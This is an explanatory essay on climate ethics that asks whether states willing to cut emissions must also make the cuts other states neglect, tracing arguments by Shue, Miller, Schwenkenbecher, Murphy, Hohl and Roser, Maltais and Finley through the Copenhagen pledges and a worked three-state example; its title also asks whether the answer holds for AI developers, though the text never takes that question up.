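# Must willing states make the emission cuts that other states neglect, and does the answer hold for AI developers?

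## What is left undone when a state cuts less than its share

Climate change mitigation is the effort to slow global warming by emitting less greenhouse gas or removing it from the air. Most of this work falls to states, because their laws and energy systems shape everyone else's emissions. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly all states accepted the goal of holding warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. But no authority divides the work among them, and many do much less than any plausible division would assign to them. Since the 1990s, political philosophers have argued about whether a state that is willing to do its part should wait until others act, do only its own share, or also make some of the cuts that others have neglected.

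### Why one state can make another's cut

One state can make a cut that another has neglected because carbon dioxide has the same effect on global temperature wherever it is emitted. The gas spreads through the whole atmosphere and much of it stays there for centuries, so warming depends on the total emitted over time. In its 2021 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, estimated that each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide raises global temperature by about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. The relation is nearly linear. People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, which corresponds to about 1.1°C of warming at the central estimate.

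Every temperature limit corresponds to a fixed total of emissions, called the carbon budget, and warming stops only once net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero. Michel Bourban's handbook chapter *Mitigation Duties* (2023) cites the IPCC's 2022 estimates of the remaining budget, which were 500 billion tonnes for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C and 1,150 billion for a two-in-three chance of staying within 2°C. Ten more years of emissions at the 2010s rate would use up about four-fifths of the smaller budget, and several of those ten years have already passed.

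The budget is one total for the whole world. In principle, if one state emits a billion tonnes more than it should and another emits a billion tonnes less, the total and the warming stay the same. But methane and the other greenhouse gases need strong cuts of their own, and a cut in one country can raise emissions in another, for instance by making fuel cheaper there.

Some joint tasks do not allow this kind of substitution or reward a partial effort. The philosopher Anne Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Bridging The Emissions Gap*, gives the example of a heavy armoire that takes four people to lift. If only three turn up, none of them has any reason to try. She argues that emission cuts are different because each one adds to the result. Cuts still help if the world misses a limit such as 2°C, because governments drew that line on a continuous scale and damage does not begin there. The IPCC cannot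 rule out tipping points, such as a sharp increase in Antarctic melting, but it finds that they become more likely as warming increases, so cuts reduce that risk even if the world exceeds the limit.

### Fair shares

A state's fair share is the cut it would owe if every state did what justice requires. Schwenkenbecher calls this an "ideal fair share", where "ideal" refers to the assumption that all the other states, or enough of them, comply. The shares belong primarily to states. David Miller (2009) defends this view in *Global Justice and Climate Change*, arguing that nation-states are the collective agents able to coordinate individual behaviour on the necessary scale.

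The size of each state's share is an old dispute. The polluter pays principle sets it by a state's past and present emissions. The ability to pay principle sets it by wealth and technical capacity, whoever caused the problem. A third approach gives each person an equal claim to what the world can still emit, so states with high emissions per person have to cut the most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* reviews objections to all three at length. For example, early emitters did not know that their emissions were harmful, and ability to pay has no connection with fault. Emissions may also be the wrong thing to divide equally, since people care about the energy and food they get, and hardly at all about the emissions.

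Bourban finds that the leading principles broadly agree that rich states should bear most of the burden. They differ on states that are poor but emit a lot, or rich but emit little. The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework, one attempt to quantify these principles, gives equal weight to a state's cumulative emissions since 1990 and to its income above a development threshold. For 2010 it assigned 29.4 per cent of the world's total obligation to the United States, 26 per cent to the European Union, 5.1 per cent to China and 0.3 per cent to India. Under the same principle, it projected that China's share would rise to 21.8 per cent by 2030 and the United States' share would fall to 21.6 per cent.

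A later calculator lets the user choose how far back responsibility goes and how much income to exempt. Holz, Kartha and Athanasiou, whose 2018 results Bourban reports, used it to compare the pledges of the time with a path to 1.5°C. Across the settings they thought defensible, the United States had pledged 16 to 24 per cent of its fair share, the European Union 21 to 23 per cent and Japan about 10 per cent. A government that rejects both responsibility and capacity as measures would not accept these figures, but they suggest that a state can fall so far short that the choice of principle hardly affects whether it counts as doing its share. Holz and colleagues also found that the fair shares of rich states exceeded any cut those states could plausibly make at home, so they must meet part of their share by paying for cuts abroad. A state's "cut" therefore includes the cuts it pays for elsewhere.

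### Noncompliance and nonideal theory

Noncompliance is doing less than one's fair share despite being able to do all of it. Miller (2013), in *Taking up the slack?*, describes noncompliers as agents who could have chosen to comply but shirked their part of a shared responsibility. A state that misses its target because a war has wrecked its economy is not a noncomplier in this sense, although the emissions it fails to cut do just as much harm.

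Philosophers disagree about whether the reason for a shortfall should matter to anyone else. *Partial Compliance Theory*, a survey of the field by Henrik Kugelberg and Stemplowska, discusses a case from Peter Singer. Ten children are drowning in a pond, and ten adults stand on the shore, each able to save all ten. Nine of the adults walk away. On what the survey calls the makes-no-difference view, the adult who stays must do exactly what she would have to do if a fallen tree had kept the other nine from the water. Defenders of the fair share view hold that other people's noncompliance may change which actions she is morally required to take, but cannot increase the burden she must bear beyond her fair share.

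Taking up the slack means doing more than one's fair share because others have done less than theirs. Hohl and Roser (2011), in *Stepping in for the Polluters?*, describe it as trying to compensate for the non-compliers' failure to reduce emissions. A state whose emissions drop below its target in a recession is not taking up the slack, because the drop is not a response to other states' shortfall.

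This question belongs to nonideal theory, the part of political philosophy that asks what people or states owe when some do not do their duty. The distinction between ideal and nonideal theory comes from John Rawls. Ideal theory, he wrote, asks "what a perfectly just society would be like" (quoted in the Cambridge Rawls Lexicon entry *Ideal and nonideal theory*, 2015), and presumes that everyone in that society acts justly. Eric Brandstedt points out in *Non-Ideal Climate Justice* (2017) that writers also use "nonideal" for theories that start from political feasibility and for theories about the transition to a just society. He thinks the sense that concerns noncompliance is probably the most common in climate ethics, and it is the relevant one here.

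A fair share is a product of ideal theory, and it does not automatically apply when other states default. Kugelberg and Stemplowska illustrate this with an example from David Estlund. A patient in pain needs pill A, which causes nausea worse than the pain, and pill B, which removes the nausea. If the pharmacy runs out of pill B, the patient is better off taking neither. Similarly, a cut that is right for a state when every state cuts may still be right when the largest emitter does nothing, but that takes a separate argument. Brandstedt quotes Simon Caney's question, "Where should the shortfall lie?" Unless someone gets the noncompliers to make their cuts, it lies either with the willing states or with the people whom the extra warming harms.

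### The options of a willing state

A willing state is one prepared to do at least its fair share. Schwenkenbecher describes three options for such a state when others don't do theirs. It can do less than its fair share, on the ground that it has no duty to act while others ignore theirs. It can do exactly its fair share regardless of what others do. Or it can do more, within its capacity, which she defends for states with the means to cut deeply.

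Schwenkenbecher's main example of a state doing less than its share is Australia in 2012. The government promised unconditionally to bring emissions 5 per cent below their 2000 level by 2020. It would cut them by up to 15 per cent, or by 25 per cent, only if other states agreed to substantial cuts of their own. This second promise was a conditional pledge, meaning one that depends on others making comparable efforts. She thinks the unconditional part fell far below Australia's fair share.

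Suppose the world needs to cut emissions by 100 units and three states have to make the cuts. State A is rich and large, B is rich but smaller, and C is poor. Their fair shares are 50, 30 and 20. A could cut its 50 but cuts nothing. C cuts its 20. B can cut up to 55, and a larger cut would be more than anyone could reasonably ask of it.

| Course of action | A cuts | B cuts | C cuts | Units missing |
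|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three do their fair shares | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| A cuts nothing and B waits for A | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| A cuts nothing and B does exactly its share | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| A cuts nothing and B goes to its limit | 0 | 55 | 20 | 25 |

If B waits, it adds 30 missing units to A's 50, which leaves 80 missing. If B does its share, only A's 50 are missing. If B goes to its limit, it makes up half of those, and neither B nor C can supply the other 25. If each unit stood for 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, then at the IPCC's central estimate the missing cuts would add about 0.36°C of warming when B waits, 0.23°C when it does its share and 0.11°C when it goes to its limit. In the real world, the missing units correspond to the emissions gap, the difference between the emissions that current pledges imply and the level that a temperature goal allows.

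The table leaves C at 20 throughout. That fits Schwenkenbecher's argument, which places the duty to do more on capable states, those with the economic and technical means to reduce their emissions greatly. The table also holds A's conduct fixed, though in practice A may respond to what B does. B's refusal to cut might push A into cooperating, or give other states an excuse to stop as well. Extra cuts by B might encourage A to cut, or lead it to make less effort.

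### May, must and force

Three questions about B are easy to confuse: whether it may cut less than 30, whether it must cut more than 30, and whether anyone may force it to cut more than 30.

One can deny that B may cut less than 30 without claiming that it must cut more. Henry Shue, one of the first philosophers to write about climate change, used this distinction to criticize rich governments in a 2011 article that Schwenkenbecher quotes. Negotiators often presented their governments as refusing only to do more than their fair share until others had done theirs. In Shue's view, several of these governments, including the United States, were refusing to do even their own share. In the example, B can complain that A is getting away with something whether B stops at 30 or at 0, but it has done its part only in the first case.

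A duty to do more does not automatically give others a right to enforce it. Schwenkenbecher reports Miller's view that, in the climate case, states which have done their share have a humanitarian obligation to take up the slack. This gives them good reasons to act, but nobody may legitimately force them. The position rests on a common view, which Bourban adopts from Laura Valentini, that others may rightfully enforce duties of justice but not duties of charity or friendship. If B owes its extra 25 units as a matter of justice, other states could in principle back the demand with penalties, but if the obligation is humanitarian, they can only urge and criticise B.

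It would also matter who did the coercing. Kugelberg and Stemplowska consider an international body whose members turn refugees away and then coerce other states into admitting them. The coerced states seem to have a complaint, but they can hardly resist, since they have duties to the refugees too. If A, having cut nothing, threatened B with tariffs unless it went to 55, B's complaint would be stronger than theirs, because B would already have done its share.

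Pressing A to cut raises none of these difficulties about extra burdens, since A's 50 units are its own share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes first-order responsibilities, to cut emissions or bear the costs, from second-order responsibilities, to make sure others meet theirs. B may well have both. Caney lists six ways of responding to noncompliance, and extra cuts by the willing are only one of them. If B could get A to do even half of its share, total cuts would rise by 25 units, as much as if B raised its own cut from 30 units to its limit.

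## 1994 to 2015: Shue on whether a state may wait for others to act

Governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992 without settling how to divide the cost of limiting warming. In the negotiations that followed, few were willing to take expensive measures without some assurance that others would too. In *After You*, Shue (1994) asked whether rich states may make their own cuts conditional on what poor states do. He concluded that they may not, at least for a large part of their emissions, and his argument does not need a complete theory of fair shares.

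### Emissions that a state has no right to

Shue assumes only that the world's total emissions must stop rising, although he is convinced that they must fall sharply. While economies run on fossil fuels, the poorest people cannot escape poverty without emitting more, so the total can stay level only if the rich cut at least as much as the poor add. Even then, the rich are asking the poor to accept permanently far lower emissions per person than their own. Shue thinks no people in recorded history has chosen to live so far below a level that others had reached and that it could have sustained for a while.

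How much the rich must spend on their cuts depends, in his view, on what kind of act a cut is. Most people think it much worse to go on wrongfully harming others than to fail to start helping them. If a cut is a form of help, a state has some say over how much it gives and on what terms. If its emissions wrong other people, it has to stop. (Shue sets aside cuts that save money, such as replacing wasteful light bulbs. Refusing those, he writes, is like refusing to rescue a drowning person when the swim would do you good.)

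Shue argues that the emissions wrong people because the atmosphere can take up only a limited amount of greenhouse gas before temperatures rise, and for practical purposes nobody can increase that amount. While people believed the capacity was unlimited, it did not matter who used how much. Once it is scarce, whatever one state uses is unavailable to the others. Making others worse off is not always wrong, since a shopkeeper who loses customers to a fair competitor has no complaint. But a state that emits more than its fair share takes the excess from shares that other people badly need.

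Shue argues that states have fair shares of emissions even before a treaty assigns them. People judge treaties themselves to be fair or unfair, so some standards of fairness must come before any agreement. If he is right, a state has no right to its excess emissions and must eliminate them at its own expense, even if no treaty ever comes. It also may not offer to give them up in return for concessions, because that would be a threat to go on doing wrong, which Shue calls "simple bullying".

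Shue does not say exactly where a fair share ends, but some shares are clearly too large, just as a ball that lands among the spectators is clearly out. He uses figures from the economist Thomas Drennen, who calculated that the industrialised countries had 15.7 per cent of the world's people and produced 48.5 per cent of its carbon emissions. Developing countries other than China had 51.9 per cent of the people and produced 14.9 per cent of the emissions. Annual carbon dioxide emissions came to 11.9 tons per person in the industrialised world and 1.1 tons per person in the developing world.

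Someone who thinks that long use gives a state a right to its emissions would reject this comparison, and Shue's main answer is that he cannot imagine a plausible defence of such inequality. He also treats a tenfold gap in emissions as roughly a tenfold gap in living conditions, while conceding that rich countries waste much of their energy. Neither weakness damages the argument much, because it requires only a standard by which the excess is large. For the richest emitters, the excess is large under all the leading principles for dividing the burden.

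Most of the article deals with a fairly easy case, in which a rich state waits for a poor state that emits far less than its share and so is not shirking. A rich state that waits for another rich state has a better excuse. In a footnote, Shue says that a state should normally still do its own share when others unfairly fail to do theirs, provided that the shares are fair and success does not require everyone to take part. He uses David Hume's comparison of an arch and a wall. An arch collapses if one stone is missing, so there is no point in adding a stone when the other builders have left, but a wall that is lower than planned may still do some good. Shue thinks controlling warming is more like building a wall. He does not discuss in the footnote whether states that do their share must also make the cuts that others neglect.

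### The conditional pledges around Copenhagen

Around the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009, several governments announced emission targets for 2020 that depended on what others would do. Schwenkenbecher lists some of them. The European Union promised a cut of 20 per cent, or 30 per cent if other countries made similar commitments under an international agreement. Norway offered a cut of up to 40 per cent from its 1990 level, Japan 25 per cent and New Zealand 10 to 20 per cent, all on condition of a comprehensive global agreement.

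Australia gave more detailed conditions for exceeding its unconditional 5 per cent cut. It would cut emissions by up to 15 per cent if major developing economies agreed to restrain theirs substantially and advanced economies made commitments comparable to its own. It would cut them by 25 per cent only under an agreement that could hold greenhouse gases at or below 450 parts per million of carbon dioxide equivalent.

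Pledges like these can block one another, since each government makes its larger cut depend on an agreement among states that are also waiting for one. Copenhagen produced no binding treaty. In 2011 governments agreed to negotiate one by 2015, but it would not take effect before 2020, the year by which they had promised the cuts. A government that held strictly to its conditions could therefore reach 2020 without having to make the larger cut.

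### Shue's reply in 2011

Shue attacked this kind of bargaining in *Face Reality?* (2011), the article from which Schwenkenbecher takes the distinction between two refusals. He compared climate politics to the rule in Joseph Heller's *Catch-22* under which an airman could leave the service if he was insane, but wanting to leave proved that he was sane. In the climate negotiations, each side cited justice as a reason to wait for the other, and the result was paralysis.

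The governments that Shue criticised were holding back their own fair shares. A government that refuses only to do more than its share may have a reasonable complaint, but nobody had yet asked these governments to take on anyone else's share.

Suppose several rescuers each have one bleeding victim to save. If one rescuer does nothing, the others have no less reason to treat their own victims. The idle rescuer has wronged her victim, and perhaps her colleagues too, but a second rescuer who stops work in protest leaves another person bleeding.

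Shue argues that when everyone is waiting for others to act, whoever is able to move first has a duty to do so. A state can lead without exceeding its fair share, by making the cuts it owes before others make theirs. In the example of the three states, B must cut its 30 units without waiting for A. In the essay, Shue leaves open whether a state must ever do more than its fair share, and so whether B owes the other 25.

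On this view, a conditional pledge is objectionable only if the condition applies to something the state already owes. If the European Union's full share was 20 per cent, the other 10 was extra, and Shue's distinction gives no reason to object to the condition. If its share was 30 per cent or more, the condition held back cuts that it owed anyway. The second case is more likely, since Holz and colleagues estimate that even the Union's later pledge was less than a quarter of its fair share. Australia's position was weaker still if Schwenkenbecher is right that its unconditional 5 per cent fell far short of what it owed.

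### When holding back would be justified

Schwenkenbecher accepts that a state may sometimes hold back, and she describes two situations in which it could.

In one of them, refusing to contribute works as a sanction. It reduces the total effort at first but may increase it later, if the others see the refusal as punishment for their own defection and conclude that defecting leaves them worse off. By making its contribution conditional, a state signals that the choice is between fair cooperation and none. This works only if the others believe the threat and if the shared benefit is worth more to them than what they save by defecting. In the other situation, too few people have come to lift the armoire, so one more person's effort achieves nothing.

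Every emission cut reduces the total, so emissions are not like the armoire. Schwenkenbecher adds that a state's cuts can have effects beyond the tonnes they save. Technologically advanced states can develop cleaner technology that makes cutting easier for everyone. Even a small state can show that a low-emission economy works, which makes it harder for politicians elsewhere to call it impossible or too expensive. A state that acts can also reassure others whose pledges depend on its conduct. However, the Copenhagen pledges mostly depended on an international agreement, so one state's cuts would not have met their conditions, though they might have made an agreement more likely.

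It is harder to rule out that withholding cuts could work as a sanction. Schwenkenbecher thinks a refusal would most likely just prolong the refusals of others, since states dislike being at a disadvantage and treat each other's inaction as a reason for their own. She does not support this prediction with cases in which governments tried such a threat. She also argues that being wrong would do serious harm, because later cuts will not undo the warming caused by the delay.

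The sanction may also fail because a government that ignores a threat to withhold cuts loses little itself. Maltais, in *Failing international climate politics and the fairness of going first*, points out that present cuts benefit future generations much more than the people who make them, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long. Most of the harm from withholding cuts would therefore fall on people not yet born, who have done nothing to deserve a sanction and cannot respond to one, and the poor among them would suffer most.

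If such a threat worked, Shue and Schwenkenbecher would disagree about it. Schwenkenbecher allows a state to hold back when this is likely to secure fair cooperation. Shue's 1994 argument has no such exception for emissions that a state has no right to. Suppose a rich state could bring a larger emitter into a treaty by threatening to continue its own excess emissions for another five years. The victims of warming might end up better off, but the state would have used harm to them as a bargaining tool. No state faced this choice over the Copenhagen pledges, because they had not produced the treaty they depended on by the time Schwenkenbecher wrote.

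### Who pays for going first

A state that goes first may pay much more than it would if everyone acted together. Maltais cites an economic model in which the rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) start to cut in 2012, Brazil, Russia, India and China join in 2031, and the rest of the world joins in 2051. In 2016 the OECD countries pay about $200 billion, twice what they would have paid had all countries started together. In 2051 they pay just under $800 billion instead of $500 billion. Maltais warns that the model does not really represent states that lead in order to improve cooperation. Those states also face the risk that nobody will follow, and there is no international body to credit their early efforts when governments later divide the burden.

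Maltais argues that these extra costs need not be unfair. In his view, the main problem is that conditions for cooperation are so poor that hardly any state complies, not that a few states are defaulting while similar states comply. He contrasts this with the effort to protect the ozone layer, which succeeded under much better conditions. A few countries and companies caused most of the damage, the United States expected to gain far more than it paid, and industry soon found inexpensive substitutes for the harmful chemicals. Climate policy has none of these advantages, so somebody has to create better conditions, and Maltais treats the cost of doing so as a start-up cost of the whole project.

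The same question arises with taxes. Somebody has to establish a tax system before anyone can ask what each person should pay, or whether honest taxpayers should make up for evaders. Maltais thinks states can divide this kind of work fairly too. He would give most of it to the states most strongly connected to the problem, because they caused more of it, benefited more from it or have more capacity to deal with it. On each of these grounds he picks out the highly developed members of the G20.

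A critic could object that poor conditions for cooperation are just some governments' refusal to cooperate, so "start-up costs" is only a new name for the burden that the unwilling have left to others. Maltais replies that the same reasoning would undermine ordinary political duties. People could often provide public goods without a government if everyone did their part voluntarily, yet most theories of justice still require a conscientious person to support and obey institutions that exist because others would not do their part. He admits that an anarchist would accept this consequence and reject such duties.

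His reply shows that other people's unreliability can change what a state owes, but not that going first stays within a state's fair share. If every state did what justice requires, there would be no start-up costs, and Maltais himself says that these come on top of a state's share of the eventual global scheme. He adds a way for willing states to divide the extra cost, so that it does not all fall on whichever state moves first. He expressly sets aside the question of whether the remaining leaders must pay more if some of those who ought to lead refuse.

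### Shue on doing more than one's share

By 2015 Shue had a fuller answer to governments that said they could not do their share because nobody had agreed on the shares. He argued that a state that is damaging others must stop as promptly as it can, and that it can begin without knowing its share of the common burden. He directed this mainly at the United States, whose annual emissions rose by 4.7 per cent between 1990 and 2012. He thought the country should begin at once, whatever others did, because it ranked very high on contribution to the problem, benefit from it and ability to pay. States could work out later when each had done enough, and give credit for early cuts.

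This argument was still about starting to act. Shue affirms a duty to do more than one's share in another work of the same year, *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action* (2015), about climate disasters whose probability nobody can calculate. He argues that people ought to act against such a disaster if the possible losses are massive, the cost of prevention is not excessive, and scientists both understand how it would happen and can see the conditions for it building up. The last chance to prevent it may come decades or centuries before it happens. His example is the West Antarctic Ice Sheet, whose collapse he believed had become irreversible before most people realised what was happening. The title of one of the 2014 studies he cites more cautiously describes a collapse as "potentially under way".

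A generation with the last chance to act cannot leave the work to later ones, even if it has so much to do only because earlier generations did too little. Shue, who counts himself among the grandparents who failed, thinks today's parents are right to feel unfairly treated. They may even claim compensation from the old, for example through a surcharge on income tax. But he argues, following the philosopher Anja Karnein, that this unfairness does not reduce what they owe the young. If you owe a friend $10 and a stranger cheats you out of $5, you still owe your friend $10.

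He then applies the argument to people alive at the same time, with a case much like Singer's pond. If two adults could each save one of two drowning children and one adult walks away, the other ought to save both if she can do so safely. She need not take on more than she can reasonably bear, but the other adult's departure does not lower that limit. Shue thereby answers the question he had left open in 2011, and he notes that Caney had already reached the same conclusion about climate change. Most of the paper concerns generations, and Shue does not say how far above its fair share any particular state would have to go.

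Shue does not give a general definition of a reasonable burden, except to say that everyone has a few basic rights that no one can require them to give up. He thinks the question need not arise here because fast cuts are affordable, and he quotes a 2015 report by the bank Citigroup that found the extra costs of a low-carbon path were limited and would eventually lead to savings. But that report compared the costs with the whole world's income, and a duty to take up the slack matters most when much of the world is not contributing. The model that Maltais cites is closer to that situation, and in it the rich countries' costs doubled. Even so, $200 billion was less than 1 per cent of their combined income in 2016. That is hardly an unreasonable burden for the group, but it would be far heavier for one or two states trying to cover for all the rest.

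## 2008 to 2014: whether it is too unfair to require more than a fair share

Shue limits the duty to do more by how heavy the burden may become, but even a light burden can be unfair. If your flatmate never washes up, you could easily wash a few extra plates each evening, but you may think that nobody can require you to. Many people similarly think that a rich state that has done its part need not cut emissions further, even if it could easily afford to, because the rest is somebody else's job. Between 2008 and 2014 several philosophers argued over how much this complaint should count.

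### Miller's case against a duty to do more

In lectures at Tsinghua University in Beijing in March 2008, Miller asked what a state owes when others break a fair climate agreement. He assumed that the agreement gives each state a clear, public target. He would set the targets so that every society above the poverty line gives up the same amount of economic growth per head.

Miller gives two arguments against requiring a state to go beyond its target. The first is that it is unfair to ask one party to do more of a common task merely because others refuse to do their part. The second is that if some states show that they will make up the difference, states that already do too little have a reason to do even less. Only the second argument depends on how governments respond to each other's cuts.

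Miller also denies that a state may do only as much as others do on average. If the states doing more than average reduce their efforts to the average, the average drops, and they could do so again until every state does as little as the worst. A state that emits more than its target allows also harms the victims of warming, whatever others do. A state that meets its target can say that its remaining emissions are not wrongful, and that the states that exceeded their targets are responsible for the harm from the excess. Miller lets a state bluff by threatening to withhold its cuts, but if the bluff fails, it still owes its full share.

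He makes one exception: if the world were quickly approaching a tipping point and only further cuts could prevent a disaster, justice to the victims might outweigh fairness among states. Even then, he thinks a compliant state that refused to make further cuts would not be open to the same criticism as a defaulter.

The unenforceable humanitarian obligation that Schwenkenbecher attributes to Miller comes from his chapter *Taking up the slack?*, first published in 2011, not from these lectures. The two positions are compatible, but in the lectures Miller mostly argues that a state may stop at its share, while in the chapter he argues that it has a moral reason to do more. The lectures cover enforcement only against defaulters. Miller thinks compliant states could reasonably make trade agreements conditional on their partners meeting their emission targets. In the three-state example, B could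 use trade conditions to hold A to its 50 units, but on the chapter's view nobody could use them to push B beyond 30.

Much of this assumes that a fair agreement has already set the targets. No climate treaty has given all states targets that they accept as fair, so a state that claims to have done its part usually relies on its own estimate of its fair share. This makes Miller's distinction between wrongful and innocent emissions much harder to apply.

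### Murphy's limit on sacrifice

The philosopher Liam Murphy reached a similar conclusion about beneficence, the duty to benefit other people, in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). On his "collective principle of beneficence", a person has to make sacrifices only until she is no better off than she would expect to be if everyone complied. Within that limit, she must do as much good as she can. Suppose full compliance would cost every well-off person $200 a year in aid. If half of them give nothing, the others still owe only $200 each. Murphy admits that this leaves people in need worse off than they would be if those who give gave more.

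Schwenkenbecher considers whether Murphy's principle would let a state refuse to cut more than its fair share of emissions, because the remaining cuts are other states' responsibility. However, the principle limits how much a state must sacrifice, and the same sacrifice can produce larger or smaller cuts. Suppose B's share is 30 units, which cost it $10 billion each, or $300 billion in total. A has cut nothing, so it still has old coal plants, and replacing them would save 30 units at only $5 billion per unit. If A let B pay for this, B could cut those 30 units in A and another 15 at home for the same $300 billion. Murphy's principle would then require B to cut 45 units, at no more cost to B than if everyone had complied.

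The principle may also allow B to do less than 30. It compares B's well-being with what it would have been under full compliance, and the extra warming from A's failure to do its share makes B worse off. Under the wording Schwenkenbecher quotes, B could apparently count that loss towards its sacrifice. The deduction would be small for a rich state that suffers little from warming in the near future, but Shue and Miller would not allow any deduction.

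Murphy accepts that, on his principle, the rescuer who stays in a case like Shue's two drowning children has no duty to save the second child. He explains the strong reaction against this conclusion as a judgement of character. Someone who could leave the second child to drown would be appallingly indifferent, even if she did nothing terribly wrong. He adds that a person inclined to rescue the first child would very likely want to rescue the second too, and should not try to lose that motive.

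This is hard to accept, because it leaves the second child with no claim on the only person still there to help. *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008), a blog post about Murphy's view, applies the same appeal to fairness to the people who need help. If we should not have to suffer because of others' moral failings, neither should they, and their suffering is much worse than ours would be. Once A defaults, somebody has to bear an unfair burden, so we cannot decide whether B must help by considering only the unfairness to B. We also have to compare it with the unfairness to the victims.

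### Two complaints about unfairness

Hohl and Roser argue that states have a reason to make up for the cuts that others neglect, because dangerous climate change will violate many people's human rights. They accept that other considerations could outweigh this reason, and ask whether unfairness does. They distinguish two complaints that a willing state might make.

One argument that this is too unfair is that the state falls behind the shirkers. If B cuts 55 units while A cuts none, B pays more for energy and its exporters may lose customers to A's. Schwenkenbecher notes that Hohl and Roser, as well as Miller, find this unconvincing, because B is already behind A when it cuts only its fair share of 30. If falling behind were enough to excuse B from the extra 25, it would also excuse B from its own share whenever A cut nothing.

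B might answer that falling behind can excuse it from making up for someone else's neglect, but not from stopping its own wrongdoing. This position is coherent and close to Miller's. But B is now relying on the difference between its own share and A's, and comparing their positions adds little to the argument.

The other complaint is that B has to pay for 55 units, when it would have paid for only 30 if everyone had complied. This would be unfair even if A had wasted all the money it saved and gained no advantage over B. But it gives B no excuse for doing less than 30, because those units were always its fair share. Hohl and Roser accept that the extra cost is unfair, but they do not think the unfairness is decisive when the alternative is that more people suffer human rights violations.

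Pölzler (2011), in *Comment on Sabine Hohl and Dominic Roser. Stepping in for the Polluters?*, accepts Hohl and Roser's argument that the victims' rights can outweigh the unfairness, but expects it to apply to few states and to a small part of the missing cuts. He suggests that unfairness counts for more when the extra cuts are expensive or achieve little, when the shirkers could have complied cheaply, or when they shirked in order to make others pay. States also have other moral tasks, and a state that spent 80 or 90 per cent of its resources for moral goals on climate change would have to neglect people who are suffering now.

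Pölzler has another reason to expect that few states owe extra cuts. He thinks only states that comply with their own duties can have a duty to take up the slack, and few rich states comply. Norway, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Austria and Canada were all far from meeting their targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for developed countries.

That limits how much help anyone can expect, but it should not limit what states owe. Suppose B's fair share is 30 units and it can cut 55, but it cuts only 20. It would be strange if failing to cut the last 10 units of its share released B from cutting the 25 beyond it. It is better to say that B owes both and should finish its own share first.

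Philosophers who accept the duty disagree about whether unfairness weighs against it. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, contrasts two answers. Keith Horton holds that the objection from unfairness grows stronger as a person takes on more of other people's work, so it can end the duty before the burden alone would. Anja Karnein, whom Shue followed on duties to future generations, holds that the unfairness grounds a complaint against the shirkers but doesn't weaken the duty. On Horton's view, B might be free to stop after cutting 45 units, even if cutting 55 would not be too great a burden. On Karnein's view, B would have to cut 55 but would have a claim against A.

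Finley is inclined to agree with Karnein. Cohen, Murphy and Miller object that a moral principle requiring people to do more would treat them unfairly. Finley replies that the unfairness comes from the people who leave their work to others. These people wrong both those they fail to help and those who have to do more. This answers the worry that a duty to take up the slack excuses shirkers, since A remains responsible for its 50 units even if B makes some of them. Finley does not try to say how much extra anyone must do.

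### Schwenkenbecher on injustice and delay

Schwenkenbecher wrote in 2013 about the emissions gap expected for 2020, which the United Nations Environment Programme had estimated at 8 to 13 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. No single state could close the gap at an acceptable cost, so she argued that capable states had to close it together. She accepted that a duty to take up the slack is controversial when the cost is high. Two features of the gap strengthen the case, and Miller had already identified both as relevant to judging noncompliance.

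One argument for requiring states to do more than their fair share is that leaving other states' neglected cuts unmade is an injustice to the victims of climate change, who did least to cause it. Schwenkenbecher describes continued emissions as a way for the well-off to live at the victims' expense.

This assumes that emissions can wrong future people, which raises the non-identity problem. Climate policies affect how people live and when they have children, and therefore who is born. Someone born into a hotter world in 2150 might never have existed if governments had acted earlier, so it is hard to say that the delay made her worse off. Schwenkenbecher does not try to solve this problem, but follows Shue in holding that we have responsibilities to whoever will be alive.

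The other feature is that the damage is irreversible. If shirkers can still do their part in time, the others can either do it for them or press them to comply. If it is too late for the shirkers to act, the others can only decide whether to do the shirkers' part themselves. Schwenkenbecher thinks climate change is the second kind of case, since neither later cuts nor spending on adaptation can prevent all the damage that a delay causes.

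This is a good argument against waiting, but willing states can also press the shirkers to comply. If A starts to comply next year, its cuts will still prevent next year's damage. B therefore has reason to press A and to cut more itself in the meantime. If B cannot do both fully, it has to judge which will prevent more warming.

Schwenkenbecher also says that the unfairness to the willing state must not exceed the unfairness to the victims. She thinks most countries could do more without reaching that limit. She cites a plan to give Australia a zero-carbon supply of non-transport energy within ten years, at a cost equivalent to 3 per cent of national income. Higher energy prices could lead to job losses, but a state that moves early can export its technology, buy less oil and gas, and have cleaner air. Every state must eventually bring its emissions close to zero, so a state that takes up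 the slack is largely making cuts sooner that it would have had to make anyway.

It is more reasonable to compare the cost of B's extra cuts with the harm those cuts would prevent than with everything that future victims will suffer. Under the second comparison, the limit would rarely apply. At 10 billion tonnes a unit, the extra 25 units would prevent about 0.11°C of warming, which would still do a great deal of harm across the world over centuries. The harm prevented would be much smaller relative to the cost for a small state whose extra effort was expensive and prevented a thousandth of a degree.

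### An emergency that does not end

Schwenkenbecher replies to Murphy that his principle concerns persistent problems, where people need a fair long-term division of the work, and that it gives the wrong result in a one-off emergency. The gap before 2020 was a kind of emergency, because the chance to stay below 2°C was disappearing. She grants that fairness should have great weight in long-term arrangements.

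This reply has become weaker since 2013. The 2020 deadline has passed, and states now face new shortfalls every year. If B owed extra cuts only because of an emergency, it could say that it has already made them and now owes only its fair share. Cutting 55 units in every period because A never starts is also a much heavier burden than cutting them once.

Finley's main real example is also a rescue that did not end. In 2013 a boat carrying around 500 migrants from Libya caught fire and sank near the Italian island of Lampedusa, and more than 300 people died. Italy then sent its navy to search for boats in distress, and Finley reports that people credited the operation with rescuing some 200,000 migrants in the year it ran. Because of the cost, Italy appealed to the rest of the European Union for help. The Union replaced the operation with one that critics said focused on border control instead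 of rescue, and thousands of people continued to die or go missing.

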